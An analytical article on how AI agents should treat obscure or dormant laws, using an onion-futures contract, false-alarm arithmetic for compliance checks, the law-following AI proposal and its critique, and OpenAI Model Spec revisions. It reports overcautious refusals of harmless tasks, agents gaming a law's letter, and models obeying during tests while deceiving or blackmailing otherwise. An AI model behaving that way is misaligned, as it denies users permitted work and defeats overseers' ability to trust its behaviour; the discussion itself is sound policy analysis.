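The calculation treats breaking the law as a harm that a large enough gain could outweigh, but some duties apply however large the gain. A shop may not sell dangerous food even if the profit would exceed the expected fine, and a person's approval would not make the sale lawful. The calculation is therefore useful for deciding how much effort to put into resolving a doubt, but not for deciding whether to break a law that clearly applies.

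This limit matters most for dormant laws. If *L* includes only the fines a deployer is likely to pay, it is close to zero for a law that nobody enforces, and the agent would always go ahead. Similarly, some agents stopped complying when Okamoto and colleagues told them that a fine was small and enforcement unlikely. A deployer can prevent this by telling the agent never to discount a violation because the authorities probably won't notice it.

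The loss can also fall on someone other than the deployer. In the onion deal, the engineer rather than the shop would probably have broken section 2(e), so an agent that counted only the shop's losses would have ignored the main legal risk.

An agent's estimate of *p* may be unreliable or unfair. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an agent that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women. It might refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman, which could break antidiscrimination law. A shop agent could make a similar mistake by treating a foreign-sounding name as evidence that a customer is under sanctions.

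Nor is refusing always the safe choice. A Spanish company that turns down a Cuban order because of US sanctions may break EU law.

### Why most warnings are false

Obscure bans affect few tasks, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks and 10 of them meet an obscure ban. A check catches 95% of the forbidden tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

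- correct flags: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- false flags: 0.02 × 9,990 = 199.8

The check raises about 209 flags, and only 4.5% of them are correct. An agent that refused every flagged task would turn away about 200 lawful tasks and stop fewer than ten violations.

The flags can still be worth reviewing. If each review takes $10 of a person's time, reviewing them all costs about $2,090, or $220 per violation found. The decision rule gives the same figure, since at a 4.5% chance that an action is illegal, asking is worth $10 if the loss from a violation is more than $220.

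If only a lawyer can answer, reviews at $300 per flag would cost about $63,000, or $6,600 for each violation. A false-flag rate of 2% may also be optimistic, given how often models reported missing facts in Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases when none were missing.

Too many questions can make people careless. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests" (OpenAI, 2025). If a tired reviewer approved half of the forbidden tasks without reading them, the check above would stop fewer than five violations instead of 9.5.

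### Checking fewer tasks

A deployer can reduce false alarms by checking only acts that are hard to reverse, regulated or unusual for the business. Signing a contract, shipping food abroad and selling a new type of product would qualify, but reordering the same pens would not. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks qualify, including 8 of the 10 forbidden ones.

| What the agent checks | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | Violations missed |
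|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 tasks | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 selected tasks, including 8 forbidden ones | 7.6 | 19.8 | 28% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 selected tasks, including 3 forbidden ones | 2.9 | 19.9 | 13% | 7.1 |
| All tasks, with a second check of every flag | 8.6 | 20.0 | 30% | 1.4 |

Checking only selected tasks reduces the number of flags from 209 to 27 but misses about two more violations. Checking the other 9,000 tasks would cost about $1,820 in reviews and find 1.9 violations, so it would be worthwhile only if the average violation cost more than about $960.

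This saving depends on the selection including the forbidden tasks, but selling T-shirts from a table or sending chocolate eggs to a customer may not look unusual to anyone. If the selection includes only 3 of the 10 forbidden tasks, as in the third row, the agent misses about 7.

In the alternative shown in the last row, the agent checks everything, and a slower second check compares each flagged act with the elements of the provision before a person sees it. The figures assume that the second check keeps 90% of the correct flags and removes 90% of the false ones, independently of the first check's errors. People then see about as few flags as they would if the agent checked only selected tasks, and the agent doesn't have to guess where the bans are. But two checks that use the same model may make the same mistakes, so the real improvement could be smaller.

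The decision should also depend on what changes during a task. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the current Model Spec in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. A legal check could work the same way. The agent would ask about an otherwise routine order if the delivery country changed or if the order switched from physical delivery to cash settlement.

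### The case for law-following AI

The calculations so far assume that the deployer wants to obey the law. Some deployers do not, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should refuse to take illegal actions for them. It proposes that the law place duties directly on agents and require developers to design agents that fulfill those duties, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. It calls agents without such limits "AI henchmen".

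The main argument for having agents refuse illegal orders is that punishment after the fact may not be enough. A human official who receives an illegal order may refuse because of conscience or fear of prison. An agent designed only to do what its user wants has neither reason to refuse. Immunity rules also often protect governments from lawsuits, so the risk of damages may not deter them from giving the order.

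In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues also explain why they would rather build agents around law than moral values. Democratically enacted laws have more legitimacy than values a company chose. Law comes from a few recognized sources, its prohibitions tend to be clearer than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about it.

These advantages are weaker for obscure prohibitions. The onion ban has an authoritative text, but its meaning depends on a chain of definitions that courts have rarely interpreted. A ban that legislators forgot decades ago is also weaker evidence of what the public wants now.

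On the other hand, good values alone would not have kept an agent from going ahead with the onion contract. Only an agent that treats the law as a separate constraint would have a reason to look for section 2(e).

Older proposals for law-abiding machines usually involved translating a small, fixed set of rules into code before the machine was deployed. O'Keefe and colleagues instead expect agents to find the relevant laws, read them in ordinary language, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. They write mainly about future agents that can do computer work as well as human experts, and regard today's agents as unreliable.

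The proposal depends on agents consulting lawyers only sometimes. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in the proceedings that if an agent had to ask a lawyer about every legal question, it would be far less efficient and the proposal much less attractive. In the base-rate example, a check that sent 2% of lawful tasks to a lawyer would cost tens of thousands of dollars per 10,000 tasks, so the agent has to resolve most doubts itself.

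A $260 onion deal is also very different from the cases the 2025 article emphasizes, which involve core constitutional and criminal law. A government could require agents to refuse orders for illegal surveillance without deciding how they should treat rarely enforced trade rules.

### How strictly an agent should obey

If every agent obeyed every law it recognized, we would have close to perfect enforcement, in which no violation goes unanswered. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. O'Keefe and colleagues mention research on what might happen if automated monitoring of the whole internet replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR. Rules that had rarely mattered could suddenly affect many people.

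Dormant rules would be especially awkward. An agent that booked camping trips might refuse to reserve a national park campsite for anyone with a dog, because the dog might bark and frighten a deer, and letting it do so would break the park rule on noisy pets. That would misapply the rule, which doesn't prohibit simply bringing a dog, and few people would want an agent to cancel their vacation over it. It would be enough for the agent to tell the customer about the rule.

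An agent's refusal is milder than prosecution because the customer can still book the campsite without the agent. That difference shrinks as people rely on agents for more tasks. If a few companies supplied most agents and those agents all refused to do the same thing, a forgotten law could become almost as effective as one the police enforced every day.

Selective obedience avoids this problem but requires someone to choose which laws the agent must obey. If the developer chooses, the proposal loses some of its claim to legitimacy, because a company is again deciding which public rules matter. If the deployer chooses, it can exclude the laws that get in its way.

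The agent could also decide by predicting how a court or a prosecutor would act, but the two predictions can lead to different decisions. The workshop proceedings discuss agents that judge whether an act is legal by predicting what a court would do. Such an agent would still take a dormant law into account, because a court might well convict someone if a prosecutor brought the case. An agent that predicted whether a prosecutor would bring the case would ignore that law and might break it.

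O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that agents should probably not obey the law perfectly, "at least for many laws". They treat how strictly an agent obeys the law and how it interprets the law as design decisions. Some laws divide benefits between groups, such as consumers and companies, so an agent that resolves an ambiguity may favor one group in a very large number of transactions.

An agent could compromise by treating uncertainty about what a law means differently from uncertainty about whether anyone will enforce it. If the meaning is unclear, the agent could accept a reasonable interpretation from a person with the authority to take that risk. If the law clearly forbids the act but nobody enforces it, the agent could decline and explain how rarely the law is used. The agent would then not have to choose which laws to obey, but it would still refuse some harmless requests until legislatures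 repealed the laws against them.

### Whether law is easier to instill than values

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique of the proposal, Katalina Hernandez Delgado accepts that the law could impose duties on agents without making them legal persons. Spain already does this with investment funds, which have their own tax numbers and can be sued and fined. Hernandez Delgado doubts, however, that developers can make agents obey reliably.

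One problem is whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its purpose. An agent trained on the letter may look for the plan closest to the forbidden one that the wording still allows. For example, it might learn that the ban on onion futures applies only to trading on a board of trade, then arrange the same bet in a private chat. An agent that follows the purpose has to judge what the law is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disagreements about values that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

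This argument is strong for vague rules, such as a duty to respect "social morality". It is weaker when a rule's purpose is on record. Congress banned onion futures after traders had manipulated the market, and an agent can learn this from history without consulting its own values. But someone still has to judge whether a harmless $260 deal should be exempt because it doesn't threaten the market, and history isn't enough to settle that.

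Hernandez Delgado also warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when oversight weakens. The paper cites experiments in which models changed their behavior when they recognized an evaluation, and others in which agents used deception and blackmail without being told to. It also points out that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why obedience to law should be easier to instill than good values.

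That criticism seems right. The 2025 article's evidence that models can read laws and use search tools shows ability, but not a lasting disposition to obey. For obscure prohibitions, lack of ability is often the more immediate problem, since an agent that has never heard of section 2(e) cannot pretend to obey it. Disposition will matter more as agents get better at finding such laws. It already matters for familiar laws, since agents in LARA often broke EU law despite having the text.

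To address these risks, Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark that tests whether an agent's legal compliance varies across contexts, training that makes lawful conduct part of the model's self-concept, and monitoring after deployment. Monitoring would be especially useful for rare laws, because no benchmark can include every situation in which one applies. But whoever monitors the agent must also know the law, or they will mistake a violation for an ordinary sale.

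### What developers tell their models

OpenAI has changed its rule on legality several times. In the 2024 draft in *Introducing the Model Spec*, it told models not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version was narrower and barred models only from doing illegal things themselves.

The difference could decide a case like the onion contract, where the engineer may have been the only party breaking the law. The 2024 wording would cover an agent that wrote up the terms, because the agent would have facilitated the violation, but the 2025 wording might not.

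By October 2025, OpenAI was telling models to "operate within applicable legal constraints", which could depend on where the developer and the user were. Neither of them could override this rule. Models were also not supposed to enforce the law, for instance by reporting their users to the authorities. An agent that followed both instructions would refuse to make an illegal contract and would raise its concern with the deployer rather than the police.

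The same version gave the results of tool calls no authority by default, because a web page might contain malicious instructions. An agent should therefore treat a statute it retrieves as evidence of what the law is, and follow it because of the separate instruction to obey the law. A claim on a supplier's web page that "federal law requires payment in advance" is much weaker evidence, so the agent should check the official code.

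OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found that the description of the root rules, which nobody can override, now emphasizes "violating applicable laws" more and preventing physical harm less. Mowshowitz considers this a bad change. Under the revision, models also should not get around a prohibition by delegating the act or carrying it out indirectly, so an agent should not pass a forbidden contract to another agent.

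The rules on side effects, such as spending money and sending emails, have moved from the root level to a level that users can explicitly override. This may change little in practice, since users could already permit many side effects. But a deployer that wants every unusual contract held for review should enforce this in software.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. An obscure prohibition creates such a situation. Good judgment can lead a model to search for the law, but it cannot supply the law's text. KIberblick notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a deployer still has to test how they behave.

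Mowshowitz says Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, emphasizes character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Spec relies more on principles and rules of action. Good character might lead an agent to take the law seriously, but it is no more help than a general rule in working out that a private bet on onion prices may be a swap.

### How to ask a useful question

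"This contract may raise legal issues. Proceed?" is a poor question. The person has to redo the agent's research or guess, and may approve the contract just to get on with other work. A useful question names the act, the provision, the jurisdiction, the element in doubt and any lawful alternatives. For the onion contract, it might contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Act | The shop and an engineer would pay each other the difference between $260 and the January price of 400 lb of onions. The shop would deliver no onions. |
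| Provision | 7 U.S.C. 2(e), which restricts who may enter into swaps privately |
| Jurisdiction | US federal law. The agent has not checked state gambling law. |
| Doubtful elements | Whether this is a swap or a customary consumer arrangement, and whether the engineer has enough invested to qualify |
| Lawful alternative | The shop buys the onions and delivers them to the engineer in January for $260. |
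| Status | The agent has not sent any terms and will drop the proposal if nobody replies by Friday. |

Whom to ask depends on which elements are in doubt. A lawyer can say whether the contract is a swap, but only the engineer knows how much they have invested. Asking a colleague whether they have more than $5 million in investments would be awkward, but offering to deliver the onions makes the question unnecessary.

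The agent should send legal questions to someone who can answer them and would not gain from approving the action. Neither the engineer, who wanted the deal, nor Seymour Cash was a good choice. A deployer should name a contact before the agent starts work. The October 2025 Spec suggested a written record of what an agent may do, including its permitted tools, maximum spending and final deadline. The same record could name the legal contact and list the contracts that always need approval.

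If the law clearly forbids the act, the agent should say so and offer an alternative instead of asking for permission. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec gives the example of a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the signature but offer to explain how to appeal an insurance decision.

The agent should save the answer with its date and the facts it was based on. A lawyer's approval of a delivery contract for onions would cover the next identical order, but not one that settles in cash or goes to another country. While the agent waits for an answer, it should not send terms the other side could accept, and it should not treat a missed deadline as approval.
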